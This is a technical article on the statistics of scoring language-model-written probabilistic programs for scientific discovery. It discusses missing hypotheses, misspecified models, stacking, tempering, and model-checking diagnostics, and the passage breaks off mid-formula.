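A program adds a lot to this sum if it fits the data well but the language model rarely writes it, and adds little if it fits the data poorly and the language model writes it often. Suppose one program has nearly all the posterior probability, but the language model writes it only once in a thousand attempts. The sum is then about 1,000, and guaranteeing a standard error of 0.05 on a forecast probability takes about 400,000 programs. A sample of 1,024 programs would contain the good one once on average, and 36% of such samples would not contain it.

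The *effective sample size*, a common diagnostic, can mislead when the language model never proposes a good program. It is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, and it measures how many programs contribute to the answer. Without a good program, the others may share the weight fairly evenly, which makes the effective sample size high. If a good program is proposed once and takes all the weight, the effective sample size falls to one, which correctly indicates that the answer rests on a single draw.

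### What happened in Domke's experiments

Domke tested the method on new problems so that the language model could not recall a published solution. Besides the rain forecast, these included estimating a politician's popularity from three pollsters of different accuracy, predicting temperatures in five cities, and mapping the density of gold along a rod from yes-or-no tests. The language model was Llama-3.3-70B, from 2024, and current models would presumably write more code that runs.

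| Problem | Usable programs | Programs with nearly all the weight | Weighted answer compared with a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 960 of 1,024 | 1 | 0.793 instead of 0.573 |
| Polling | 568 of 1,024 | 1 | No obvious benefit |
| City temperatures | 736 of 1,024 | 1 | No obvious benefit |
| Gold, 30 observations | 192 of 16,384 | 3 | Slightly better |
| Gold, 150 observations | 71 of 16,384 | 1 | Much better |

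(The appendix gives 742 usable programs for rain, where the main text has 960.)

In every row, the engine's weighting reduced a pool of dozens or hundreds of programs to a handful. In the gold problem, the result can depend on drawing a single program. That program ranked first with both 30 and 150 observations, and with 150 its estimate was close to the true density. A random batch of 1,024 from the same 16,384 programs would have included it only one time in sixteen.

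Programs that fail to run also leave fewer hypotheses to choose from, and they don't fail at random. On the polling problem, Llama-3.3-70B proposed several sophisticated programs, such as ones that treated the pollsters' error rates as related. Many of these did not compile, and the system selected a very simple program.

The answer also depends on how often the language model writes similar programs. In one coin problem, the user was almost certain that the coin was a standard penny, and 14 of 20 flips came up heads. The two highest-scoring programs received weights of 0.036 each, but several hundred lower-scoring programs that resembled one another received about 0.0032 each and together determined the answer. Domke describes the two best as "outvoted". This result is correct if the language model writes a program often because it is plausible, but if it repeats the program for unrelated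 reasons, the system still counts the repetition as evidence.

The weights in the coin results also seem to be wrong. In a second version of the problem, the coin merely looked like a standard penny. Programs with a uniform prior on the bias received weights of about 0.1 each, while programs with a bell-curve prior, centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, received about 0.03. But the exact probability of 14 heads in 20 flips is 0.048 under the uniform prior and 0.057 under the bell curve, so the bell-curve programs should have received slightly more weight, not a third as much.

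The numbers agree if the score leaves out the constant that makes the area under the bell curve equal one. Leaving it out changes 0.057 to 0.014 and makes the ratio between the two groups 3.3, as reported. Stan drops such constants by default because they don't affect the parameter estimates for a single program, but they do affect comparisons between programs. Domke warns of a related problem with truncated priors.

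The same omission could explain the rain result, if it occurred there too. The winning program has 21 noise terms, one for each day after the first, each with a very wide prior. Dropping their constants would add about 72 nats to the program's score, however badly it fitted the record. The polling winner, which lets a politician's popularity move by about ten points in a day, would benefit in the same way. The forecast of 0.793 is therefore weak evidence that weighting found a better model. The simpler programs in which rain depends only on the day before give about 0.67.

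### What ModelSMC's proof assumes

Because ModelSMC revises its programs over many rounds, a good program can emerge by steps from a mediocre one. The convergence proof by Wahl and colleagues rests on four assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means | Does it hold in the working system? |
|---|---|---|
| Support coverage | The language model can write every program with positive posterior probability | Nobody can verify this |
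| Bounded weights | No program's weight can be arbitrarily large | Probably, though there is no proof |
| Conditional independence | After resampling, the system generates each new program independently of the others | Not strictly, because each prompt carries context from earlier rounds |
| Exact likelihoods | The weights use the true marginal likelihood | No, a trained model estimates it |

The first assumption matters most for missing hypotheses. Wahl and colleagues state that if it fails, the sampler converges to the posterior restricted to programs that the language model can reach. Adding particles makes the estimate of this restricted posterior more precise, but doesn't correct the error caused by excluding the other programs.

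The working system also weights each new program by its marginal likelihood alone. The correct weight is the marginal likelihood multiplied by the prior probability of writing the program and divided by the probability of writing it after seeing the feedback, but the system cannot calculate the ratio of these two probabilities.

The effect can be large. Suppose the language model would include a certain mechanism in 10% of its programs unprompted, but includes it in 90% after the feedback recommends it. The odds that a program includes the mechanism rise from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1, a factor of 81, before the programs are weighted by the data. Without the correction, the posterior odds are multiplied by the same factor, and because the feedback depends on the data, the data are in effect counted twice.

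### Kidneys and neurons

Wahl and colleagues first tested the sampler without a language model. They gave it 20 ready-made candidate models, one of which had generated the data. That model soon made up about 80% of the particles, close to the maximum possible because the sampler kept replacing a fifth of them at random. The test shows that the sampler can identify the right model when it is among the candidates, at least when the alternatives fit far worse.

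The real applications used Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first, the researchers took a published simulator of how the kidney regulates potassium and replaced its mechanism for the hormone aldosterone with a constant. ModelSMC had to infer the missing mechanism from 40 measurements. In all ten runs, the high-weight programs had a mechanism much like the published one, and qualitatively different mechanisms had negligible weight.

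Wahl and colleagues conclude that the data are sufficient to rule out broad classes of hypotheses, but the low scores are evidence only against the mechanisms that the language model wrote. Many other mechanisms could fit the 40 measurements. The original simulator also dates from 2022, so the answer may have been in Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data.

In the second application, ModelSMC was given a standard model of a neuron and ten recordings from mouse cortex, and its task was to add the ion channels the model lacked. Wahl and colleagues used a language model to sort the 1,445 usable programs from the ten runs by the channels they contained. Programs that added only an M-current, a slow flow of potassium that steadies a neuron's firing, ranked first in nine of the ten runs. The researchers describe the conclusion as reproducible.

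However, 1,415 of the 1,445 programs contained an M-current, and hardly any used a different channel instead. Ten were the original model with nothing added. The ranking therefore mostly compares an M-current alone with an M-current plus something else.

One of the printed exchanges suggests why. Before the run had tried any extension, the language model that reviewed the original neuron model recommended an M-current as "the canonical addition" for a cell that fires regularly. The task instructions favored a similar choice, since they ruled out channels that cause bursts of firing and allowed one new channel at a time. All ten runs used the same language model and instructions, so their proposals were not independent. The M-current may well be the right answer for these cells, but the posterior weights cannot show that it beat the alternatives.

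### Fifty particles or one?

A larger population of particles should protect against settling too early on one idea. Wahl and colleagues compared the full system, which had 50 particles, with a version that had a single particle, which the language model revised repeatedly. Each version generated about 150 new programs per run and had ten runs per task. The table shows the median score of the best program, with 90% confidence intervals. Scores are negative log marginal likelihoods, so lower is better.

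| Task | 50 particles | 1 particle |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemic | −45,835 (−50,185 to −38,023) | −57,028 (−59,614 to −47,127) |
| Neuron | 256.0 (255.1 to 260.5) | 243.3 (232.4 to 258.1) |
| Kidney | 42.9 (41.5 to 45.6) | 36.5 (35.0 to 38.3) |

The single particle has the better median on all three tasks. On the epidemic and neuron tasks the intervals overlap, so ten runs are too few to tell which version is better. On the kidney task the intervals are well separated, and the single particle is better by about 6 nats. Wahl and colleagues call the performance comparable across all tasks, which overstates how well the full system did on the kidney task.

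Further runs on the neuron task show the same tendency. With the total number of new programs fixed at about 150, a population of 150 revised over 5 rounds had a median score of 267, compared with 248 for a population of 5 revised over 150 rounds. These variants had only five runs each, and their intervals also overlap.

A long series of revisions seems to produce a good program at least as reliably as a wide population does. But the comparison scores only the best program from each run, so it does not test the main purpose of a population, which is to show what other explanations remain possible.

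### When early data decide what stays in the pool

A population can also lose a good hypothesis, which may contribute to the anchoring in the number experiment by Piriyakulkij and colleagues. They showed their system the same seven numbers in two orders. When 31 came second, the system kept the hypothesis "numbers around 30". When 31 came sixth, the system had already settled on multiples of three and treated 31 as an exception.

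The order matters to a particle method because resampling can permanently delete a hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis has a weight of 0.05 after three numbers, and the system draws its next set of particles independently according to the weights. The chance of losing the hypothesis at that step is about 3% with 70 particles and about 36% with 20. Once it is gone, later evidence in its favour has no effect unless the language model happens to propose it again. The prompt lists the earlier hypotheses, which probably encourages the model to propose variations on them.

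The experimental support for this is narrower than the calculation suggests. Cutting the particles from 70 to 20 visibly changed the results in the late order but barely changed them in the early order. The experiment also used GPT-4, a model from 2023. In another task, a game of guessing a hidden rule about coloured shapes, the system matched human players more closely as it did more computing, then less closely as it did more still. This fits the idea that some of these errors come from limited search.

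Scientific data often arrive one result at a time, so the same thing could happen with them. Yuh and colleagues' system has an option to refit families that have dropped out, which allows a family that did poorly early on to be reconsidered. Another safeguard would be to rerun the search with the data in a different order and see whether the answer changes.

### How narrow are the proposals?

Researchers can measure how many of the possible explanations a language model finds only on problems where they can list them all. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of such problems. In the first, the language model must work out which parts of a network influence which others, given the effects of disturbing single parts. In the second, it reconstructs stacks of blocks from their top view. In the third, it finds logical rules linking the traits of parents and offspring.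 In each case, many answers fit the observations equally well, and a program checks them exactly.

The benchmark measures validity (the share of proposals that fit the observations), uniqueness (the share that do not repeat earlier ones), and recovery (the share of all valid answers that the language model finds). Validity often stayed high as the number of valid answers grew, but uniqueness and recovery fell. The tests included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models of 2025, and even the leading reasoning models kept returning to a small group of valid answers. The same pattern appeared with real genetic data that more than 100 hypotheses could explain.

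High validity makes this failure easy to miss. If ten explanations fit the data equally well but the language model keeps proposing the same three, every answer passes the check. The verifier then gives each of the three a weight of about a third instead of a tenth.

Chen and colleagues also explain why more sampling helps so slowly. Suppose a small group of *K* favourite hypotheses has a total probability of α, so that all the others share 1 − α. After *N* samples, the expected number of different hypotheses found is at most

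*K* + *N*(1 − α).

With 1,000 valid hypotheses, ten favourites and α = 0.99, a sample of 1,000 finds at most 20 distinct hypotheses on average. A second thousand adds at most ten more on average. If the language model gives a hypothesis zero probability under a given prompt, sampling with that prompt will never find it.

Counting leads to the same difficulty that Domke's bound describes. It arises with any source that strongly favours a few guesses, not only with language models. Newer models may spread their guesses more widely, but the benchmark results do not cover them.

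### Recalling a law and discovering one

Proposing a narrow range of hypotheses does little harm when the right answer is well known, so some benchmarks are too easy. A system that recovers a textbook equation may have inferred it from the data, or recognised the problem and remembered the formula. *LLM-PDESR* (2026) makes this argument about well-known equations in physics and tests its own system on five newly constructed equations instead.

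Recall is difficult to measure from successes alone. *LLM-ACES* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, exactly recovered 31 of 120 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and 17 of 63 from a benchmark of differential equations. The paper treats these figures as a sign of recall, but they could equally be a sign of competent inference. Its idea of replacing the variable names with neutral labels is a better test, because it removes the clue that would trigger a memory.

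Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test so far in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* They first measured recall by giving 14 language models only the names of the input and output variables in 118 problems from current research and asking for the best published formula for each. A model counted as recalling a formula if at least three of its five attempts matched it. All 14 models recalled the formula for 11 problems, and none recalled it for 46. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall rate, at 44%.

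The researchers then changed the laws by adding new terms to the published formula for each problem, and built a simulator that ran on the changed version. One example takes a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake and adds a term for energy lost with distance. The models could run experiments on the simulator before submitting a law. A submission scored 0.5 for finding the published form and 1 for finding the complete new law.

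Huang and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce known laws from memory but have difficulty discovering new structure. However, performance varies widely between models, and the best are improving. GPT-6 averaged 0.72, compared with 0.58 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.50, the score a system would get by submitting the published form every time.

On the fixed datasets, Huang and colleagues also scored the laws that each model considered before submitting one. The weaker models had considered laws as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones. When a model picked among the results of several runs, it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Numerical scoring can help in these cases, where a good hypothesis is available but the language model fails to choose it.

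### What can widen the pool?

Sampling more programs is the simplest remedy. Domke generated 1,024 programs in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, although running inference on each one takes more computation. Extra samples help when the language model can produce the right program but rarely does. They work badly when the model strongly favours a few programs, and Chen and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of guesses matters more than drawing more of them.

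*Stratified decoding* changes the distribution by spreading the samples over different parts of the hypothesis space. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, it reduced repetition but did not eliminate it. Domain rules can have a similar effect. *LLEMA* (2025) describes a search for new materials in which a language model prompted directly mostly proposed compounds that were already in a database. For one class of insulators, the overlap was almost 100%. The language model still proposed known compounds at a high rate when given a memory of its past attempts and feedback on them. The system found more new candidates when it also applied chemical rules, such as swapping elements within a known crystal structure.

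Feedback on a model's errors can point to a missing term, and it improved the proposals in the system of Yuh and colleagues. But the language model still has to interpret the errors, and the neuron experiment suggests that it may propose the standard explanation. In that experiment, Wahl and colleagues gave the language model written criticism, numerical scores or both, and the type of feedback made no clear difference.

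The last remedy is to add an explicit "none of these" option to the pool. Domke's system, ModelSMC and the system of Yuh and colleagues all divide the full weight among the programs they hold, so the weights cannot show that the right program is missing. The extra option needs its own likelihood, so someone has to decide what the data would look like if no listed program were right.

The rain record gives a crude example. The program that gives rain a probability of 1/2 every day also gives every 22-day record the same probability, so it can represent "no pattern on the list". When the only other program in the pool was the one with an unknown daily rate, the 1/2 program had a weight of 0.64 and the other had 0.36. That would have been a fair hint that the unknown-rate program was missing something. Adding the right sort of program lowered the weight of the 1/2 program to 0.09.

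Such a vague stand-in is easy to beat, however, so a mediocre program can beat it without being flagged. A flexible statistical model that can follow almost any smooth pattern would be harder to beat. Given plenty of data, it should score better than a wrong equation and worse than the correct one. With the ten or twenty observations typical of these experiments, its predictions may be too uncertain for either to happen. The option's prior weight is also a matter of judgement. The case for including the option therefore rests more on this kind of reasoning than on measured results. Even a well-designed option would show only that a hypothesis is missing, and the language model would still have to find it.

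## What does Bayesian scoring do when every candidate is wrong?

When every program in the pool is wrong, Bayesian scoring usually assigns more and more of the probability to one of them as data accumulate. Statisticians call a program misspecified when no setting of its unknowns matches the process that produced the data. They have studied the problem since at least the 1960s because almost every practical model is misspecified to some degree.

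### Two wrong coins

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The pool holds two programs with equal starting weights. One assigns heads a probability of 60%, and the other assigns it 80%. In 1,000 flips, the coin lands heads 700 times.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% program by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.2, or 2. After 700 heads and 300 tails, the odds are 0.75⁷⁰⁰ × 2³⁰⁰, or about 711 to 1. The 60% program therefore has a posterior weight of 99.9%, although it is false. The weighted forecast gives the next flip a 0.600 probability of heads.

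Both programs are ten percentage points off. The 60% program wins because it has the smaller *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the real coin. This is the average number of nats per observation by which a program's log probability falls short of the log probability under the true process. If the true process gives outcome *x* a probability *p*(*x*) and the program gives it *q*(*x*), the divergence is

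KL = Σ *p*(*x*) × ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)).

It is zero only if the two distributions match. For the two programs it comes to

60% program: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.0216 nats

80% program: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.0282 nats.

The difference is 0.0066 nats per flip, which adds up to 6.57 nats over 1,000 flips, giving the factor of 711. After 10,000 flips in the same proportions, the odds would be about 3 × 10²⁸ to 1. The pool does not contain a program with the correct 70%, which would beat the 60% program by 2.4 billion to 1 on the original thousand flips.

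### Where the posterior settles

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, shows that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a limited set of parameter values as data accumulate. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but may contain several values if the model is wrong, and Berk gives an example in which the posterior never settles among them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove under stated conditions that for a much broader class of models the posterior concentrates near the values with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence.

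The posterior can fail to settle when two candidates are equally wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a fair coin and two programs that give heads probabilities of 20% and 80%. After 1,000 flips, there is still a 92% chance that the odds favour one program by more than 100 to 1. Further flips can reverse the lead, and *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) notes that such reversals can go on forever.

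Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, published in revised form in 2017, show that the posterior can also do badly when one candidate is clearly best. The outcome depended on four variables. The candidates were ordinary regressions that used up to 50 or 100 variables, and all assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. In reality, about half the data points had no noise and sat exactly at zero, while the rest had twice the average noise variance. The four-variable regression still gave the best predictions of any candidate.

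Standard Bayesian inference favoured regressions with far too many variables. Over the first 100 observations, its squared error averaged about three times that of the best candidate. It eventually recovered, but more slowly with 100 variables than with 50. It did very well when the noise really was equal everywhere.

The points at zero cause trouble even though they lie exactly where the best regression predicts, because nearly every regression that fits the data passes close to them, whatever its other coefficients. Averaging over many complicated regressions therefore gives a forecast that is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere. This forecast resembles the real pattern of noise better than any single candidate does, so it gets a good log score while its central predictions get worse.

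Grünwald and van Ommen describe their setup as "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to learn whether real data behave this way. Their result still makes the concentration theorems less reassuring, since the posterior may need far more data than anyone has before it concentrates on the best wrong model.

### High confidence in different answers

The 99.9% weight for the 60% program also depends on luck. Across many repeats of the thousand flips, the number of heads typically varies by about 14 in either direction. The 80% program comes out ahead when there are at least 707 heads, which happens in about a third of repeats. The 60% program gets a weight above 99% in 57% of all repeats, and the 80% program does in 21%.

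Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same instability in published research. One well-known study compared nine versions of a macroeconomic model and gave one of them a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times and repeated the comparison. In 35% of the samples, one version got a probability above 0.99, and five different versions did so at least once. In a study of speech processing with brain scans from 25 people, the original analysis gave a probability of 1.00 to sound entering the network through one region, but some of the resampled datasets conclusively supported a different region.

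To find the causes, the researchers worked out how much the log odds between two linear regressions vary from one dataset to the next. When both regressions assume the same known noise variance,

variance of the log odds = *r* × *d* + ½ × *r*² × *c*.

Here *r* is the real noise variance divided by the assumed variance, *d* measures how far apart the two models' best approximations are, and *c* measures the flexibility the models do not share. If the real noise has twice the assumed standard deviation, *r* is 4, so the first term grows fourfold and the second sixteenfold. Overconfidence is therefore most likely with a few very different, flexible models that underestimate the noise. A dozen equation families proposed by a language model could easily have these properties.

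Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, propose measuring this uncertainty directly. They treat the log probability that each program gives to each observation as data, then estimate the average difference between programs and its standard error. For the two coins, the average difference is 0.0066 nats per flip, with a standard error of 0.014. This puts the probability that the 60% program is closer to the real coin at about 68%, instead of 99.9%.

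The two figures differ because only the posterior weight assumes that one of the two programs is right. Choi and colleagues then select the simplest model whose divergence is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest divergence. This addresses a common problem with large datasets, which they illustrate with the speeds of 4,215 galaxies. As they used more of the data, the standard posterior favored mixtures with more and more bell curves, because no small number of bell curves matched the data exactly.

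The method still gives only relative distances, since the randomness of the true process is unknown. It also relies on a normal approximation that needs a reasonable number of independent observations, and someone has to choose the tolerance.

### When the width of a prior picks the winner

With little data, the priors can matter more than the divergences. Suppose a laboratory weighs a standard weight 100 times on a scale whose random error has a standard deviation of one gram, and the readings average 0.3 grams too high. One program assumes that the scale has no bias, while the other treats the bias as unknown and gives it a bell-curve prior centred on zero. The table shows the effect of widening this prior when the two programs start out equally probable.

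| Standard deviation of the prior (grams) | Estimated bias (grams) | Posterior weight of the program with a bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.297 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.01 |

The estimate barely changes, and the program with a bias would also predict nearly the same next reading. But that program's weight falls from 0.90 to 0.01. A prior that is ten times wider puts about a tenth as much probability on the biases that fit, so the marginal likelihood falls by about the same factor. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example in which widening a prior from 10 to 100 or 1,000 divides a model's posterior probability by about 10 or 100.

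Widening a prior tenfold lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 2.3 nats for each parameter that the data determine closely. This penalty stays the same as data accumulate, while the advantage of a smaller divergence keeps growing. In the example of the two coins, that advantage would take about 350 flips to reach 2.3 nats. In an equation with six coefficients, widening every prior tenfold could lower the score by 13.8 nats, a factor of a million in marginal likelihood, which ten or twenty observations may not overcome.

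*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) explains the effect by splitting the marginal likelihood into a series of predictions, each made from the data so far. For the flips heads, heads, tails, the coin program with a uniform prior assigns probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4 to the successive results, which multiply to 1/12. The first few predictions come mostly from the prior. If they are poor, the program's score stays lower even if it soon learns to predict well.

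Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 data points from a curve made of waves at nine frequencies. They compared a nine-frequency model, which could match the curve, with a three-frequency model, which could not. Every coefficient had a standard normal prior. The nine-frequency model predicted new points better once it was fitted to about 50 points, but at 100 points the log marginal likelihood was still higher for the three-frequency model (53.8 against 28.9), and it stayed higher until there were 297 points. With a prior that favoured smaller coefficients at higher frequencies, the nine-frequency model did well with both small and large samples.

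They found a similar mismatch among 25 neural networks for classifying images. With a narrow prior on the networks' weights, a higher marginal likelihood went with better accuracy. With wide priors the relationship reversed, though the prior had little effect on accuracy. Part of the problem was that their approximation of the marginal likelihood heavily penalises models with many parameters.

Lotfi and colleagues do not regard sensitivity to the prior as a defect. They argue that marginal likelihood correctly measures how probable the data were before the model learned anything, and that the mistake is to treat it as a forecast of how well the fitted model will predict. For that purpose they suggest the *conditional marginal likelihood*, which scores only the later predictions. Conditioned on most of the wave data, it favoured the nine-frequency model by 28.9 to 11.45. However, the early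 observations no longer count towards the comparison, which is a serious loss when there are only twenty.

### Stacking the predictions

*Stacking* gives up on finding the true program and looks for the combination of programs that predicts best. For each observation *y*ᵢ, every program *M*ₖ makes a prediction after fitting to all the other observations, written *y*₋ᵢ. The method then chooses weights *w*ₖ, which cannot be negative and must sum to one, to maximise

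(1/*n*) × Σᵢ log Σₖ *w*ₖ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *y*₋ᵢ, *M*ₖ).

For the two coins, the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the combined forecast is exactly 0.7. Posterior weights cannot stay equal, because they are calculated as if a single program produced all thousand flips. Stacking can treat each flip as a new draw from a mixture.

Yao and colleagues tested stacking on simulated data that depended on 15 variables. They used 15 regressions, each wrong because it contained only one of the variables. Stacking predicted better than Bayesian model averaging even with small samples, and the gap remained as the data grew because Bayesian averaging ended up relying on a single regression.

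Stacking also handles duplicate models well. As Yao and colleagues added copies of one model to a pool, Bayesian averaging gave that model more weight and predicted less accurately, while stacking hardly changed. Stacking would therefore help when a language model writes the same program forty times.

Yao and colleagues found that stacking estimates predictive accuracy poorly with fewer than about five observations per parameter. An equation with six coefficients would need about thirty observations, more than most of the discovery experiments collect. Mixtures also cannot match every true distribution, as *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) points out. If the real coin landed heads 50% of the time, no mixture of 60% and 80% would match it. If the data follow a bell curve centred on 3.4 with a variance of 1, and the candidates are bell curves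 of the same width centred on whole numbers, mixing those at 3 and 4 in proportions of 0.6 and 0.4 gives the right centre but a variance of 1.24.

Stacking has a more basic limitation for scientific discovery because a program's weight is not the probability that the program is true. Equal weights on the two coin programs give a perfect forecast even though both programs are false.

### Weakening the likelihood

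Other remedies make the data count for less. *Tempering* raises the likelihood to a power below one, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. With a rate of 0.1, the odds between the two coins fall from 711 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1, and the 60% program's weight drops to 0.66. But a fixed learning rate only delays the false certainty, because with 10,000 flips in the same proportions, the odds climb back to 711 to 1.

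Tempering is better suited to correcting the width of intervals. Suppose a program assumes that measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2. Its 95% interval for the average will contain the true average only about 67% of the time, however many measurements there are. A learning rate of 1/4 doubles the interval's width, so that it contains the true average 95% of the time. Jewson (2026) notes in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a single rate cannot in general correct the intervals for all parameters at once.

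Tempering can improve predictions when the posterior has not yet concentrated near one parameter value, but has almost no effect afterwards. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate by how well the posterior predicts each new observation. It did far better than standard Bayes in their unequal-noise experiments and almost as well in most of the others. They trace the failures of standard Bayes to posteriors that had not concentrated. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that in moderate to large samples the learning rate has almost no effect on predictions, even when the model is wrong. Their proof assumes that the posterior has already concentrated, so it does not contradict the SafeBayes results.

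Choosing the learning rate is difficult too. One recent proposal was to use a posterior predictive check, but *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that this check cannot distinguish between rates in the standard linear model with normally distributed noise. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) concludes that generalised Bayesian methods, which include tempering, are not a complete solution for calibrating uncertainty.

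Standard Bayes in effect scores each parameter value separately and averages the scores. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) proposes a posterior that instead optimises the score of the averaged predictions, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. This posterior concentrates on one value if the model is correct and generally stays spread out if the model is wrong. On the two coins, it would keep the weights at 0.5 each.

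A large gap between this posterior and the standard one can therefore serve as a warning. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) tested this on mapping underground wave speeds. The two posteriors were almost identical when the assumed sensor positions were right, but clearly different when the positions were wrong. The warning would fail if the real coin were fair, because both posteriors would settle on the 60% program.

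### Priors and noise models chosen by convention

A language model that writes a probabilistic program may use customary priors and noise distributions, such as a standard normal prior and Gaussian noise. The score depends on these seemingly minor choices as well as on the equation, which is the part a scientist cares about. In the experiment by Lotfi and colleagues, conventional standard normal priors were enough to make the wrong model score highest.

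The noise model can have an even larger effect when the data contain a stray reading. Suppose one equation passes ten standard deviations from such a reading and another passes nine. If the verifier assumes bell-curve noise, this point favours the second equation by 9.5 nats, or about 13,000 to 1. If it assumes heavy-tailed noise, using Student's *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, the ratio is only 1.7 to 1. A verifier that assumes bell-curve noise could therefore choose an equation mainly because it passes slightly nearer to one bad measurement.

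Heavy-tailed noise is the traditional robust choice, although Jewson cites cases in which even Student's *t* gives outliers too much influence. Other robust methods replace the log probability with a loss that limits each observation's influence. Such a loss has no natural scale. Doubling it leaves the best-fitting parameters unchanged but makes the posterior more concentrated, so someone has to calibrate the scale before the resulting weights are meaningful.

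A simpler precaution, called sensitivity analysis, is to score the pool again under other reasonable priors and noise models and see whether the winner changes. Jewson notes that formal versions for the likelihood are rare, but an engine that already fits a dozen programs automatically could run a basic version with modest extra computation. For the laboratory scale, it would show that the weight of the program with a bias can be 0.90 or 0.08 depending on a prior that hardly affects its predictions, so the data have not settled the question. It would not help with the two coins, because neither program has a prior on its parameters or a noise setting to vary.

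## Which modelling errors do statistical checks catch, and which do they miss?

A simple test that compares the number of heads each program predicts with the number observed would reject both of the false coin programs. The program that gives heads a probability of 60% produces about 600 heads in 1,000 flips, give or take 15, but the real coin produced 700. The 80% program produces about 100 too many. Unlike posterior weights, this test can reject every candidate in the pool.

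Xu and colleagues tried four standard diagnostics on programs with known errors, then on programs that language models had written from scratch. The diagnostics caught most of the errors, but some kinds of error don't affect any of the quantities they measure.

### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with many datasets simulated from the fitted program on some statistic *T*, such as the largest value. The result is a tail probability:

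*u* = Pr(*T*(simulated) ≥ *T*(real)),  *p* = min(*u*, 1 − *u*).

A *p* near zero means the program almost never reproduces that feature of the data. Suppose a program models the number of insects on each of 100 leaves with a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts, and the average is three insects per leaf. The program then predicts about five empty leaves. If 40 leaves are empty, practically no simulated dataset will match, and the program fails. Xu and colleagues reject a program when *p* falls below 0.01. They mainly use the mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros, and they list other statistics for some error types, such as the correlation between successive values.

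The check uses the data twice, once to fit the program and once to test it, which makes it too easy to pass. If a coin lands heads 90 times in 100 flips, the program with a uniform prior estimates a bias of about 0.89 and simulates about 89 heads. The tail probability is close to a half, as it would be if the coin had landed heads 20 times, so the program will almost always pass a check on the number of heads.

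Xu and colleagues assume that *u* is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 when the program is correct. According to Tesso and Vehtari's *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026), the values generally cluster around 0.5 instead. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) concludes that such checks can therefore fail to detect a wrong model.

*Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) develops one remedy, which is to fit the program to part of the data and test it on the rest. This leaves less data for fitting. Another remedy is to leave out one observation at a time, fit the program to the others, and calculate the probability under that fit of a value no larger than the one left out. For a good program, these probabilities should be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. However, they are not independent, because the fits share nearly all their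 data. Tesso and Vehtari show that ordinary tests of evenness therefore reject too rarely, and they propose tests that account for the dependence.

### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration tests whether inference works on data from the program itself:

1. Draw a value θ₀ of the unknown from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset using θ₀.
3. Run inference on that dataset to get *S* posterior draws, θ₁ to θ_*S*.
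4. Count how many of the draws are below θ₀. This count is the rank, *r*.

After many repetitions, *r* should be spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to *S*. If the posterior is too narrow, for example, θ₀ falls outside it too often, and the ranks pile up at both ends.

A program can pass simulation-based calibration and still be wrong about the world. For example, the uniform-prior coin program passes even if the real record is fifty heads followed by fifty tails. The test draws a bias, simulates independent flips, and recovers the bias as often as it should. Because it never uses the real record, it cannot reveal that the real flips were not independent. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) states this limit and recommends combining the method with checks against real data.

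They also describe a gap in the usual test. Suppose a broken engine ignores the data and returns draws from the prior. Since θ₀ also comes from the prior, its ranks among those draws are evenly spread, and the engine passes. The remedy is to rank a quantity that also depends on the data, such as the likelihood. θ₀ usually gives the dataset it generated a higher likelihood than a random draw from the prior does, so the broken engine's ranks would be uneven.

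Ordinary simulation-based calibration tests inference across the datasets that the prior makes plausible, which may be very different from the observed data. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that tests inference conditional on the observed data.

### Sampler diagnostics

Most engines for probabilistic programs explore the posterior with *Markov chains*, sequences of draws in which each draw starts from the one before. Running several chains from different starting points shows whether they reach the same answer. The usual measure is

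R̂ = √(*V*/*W*),

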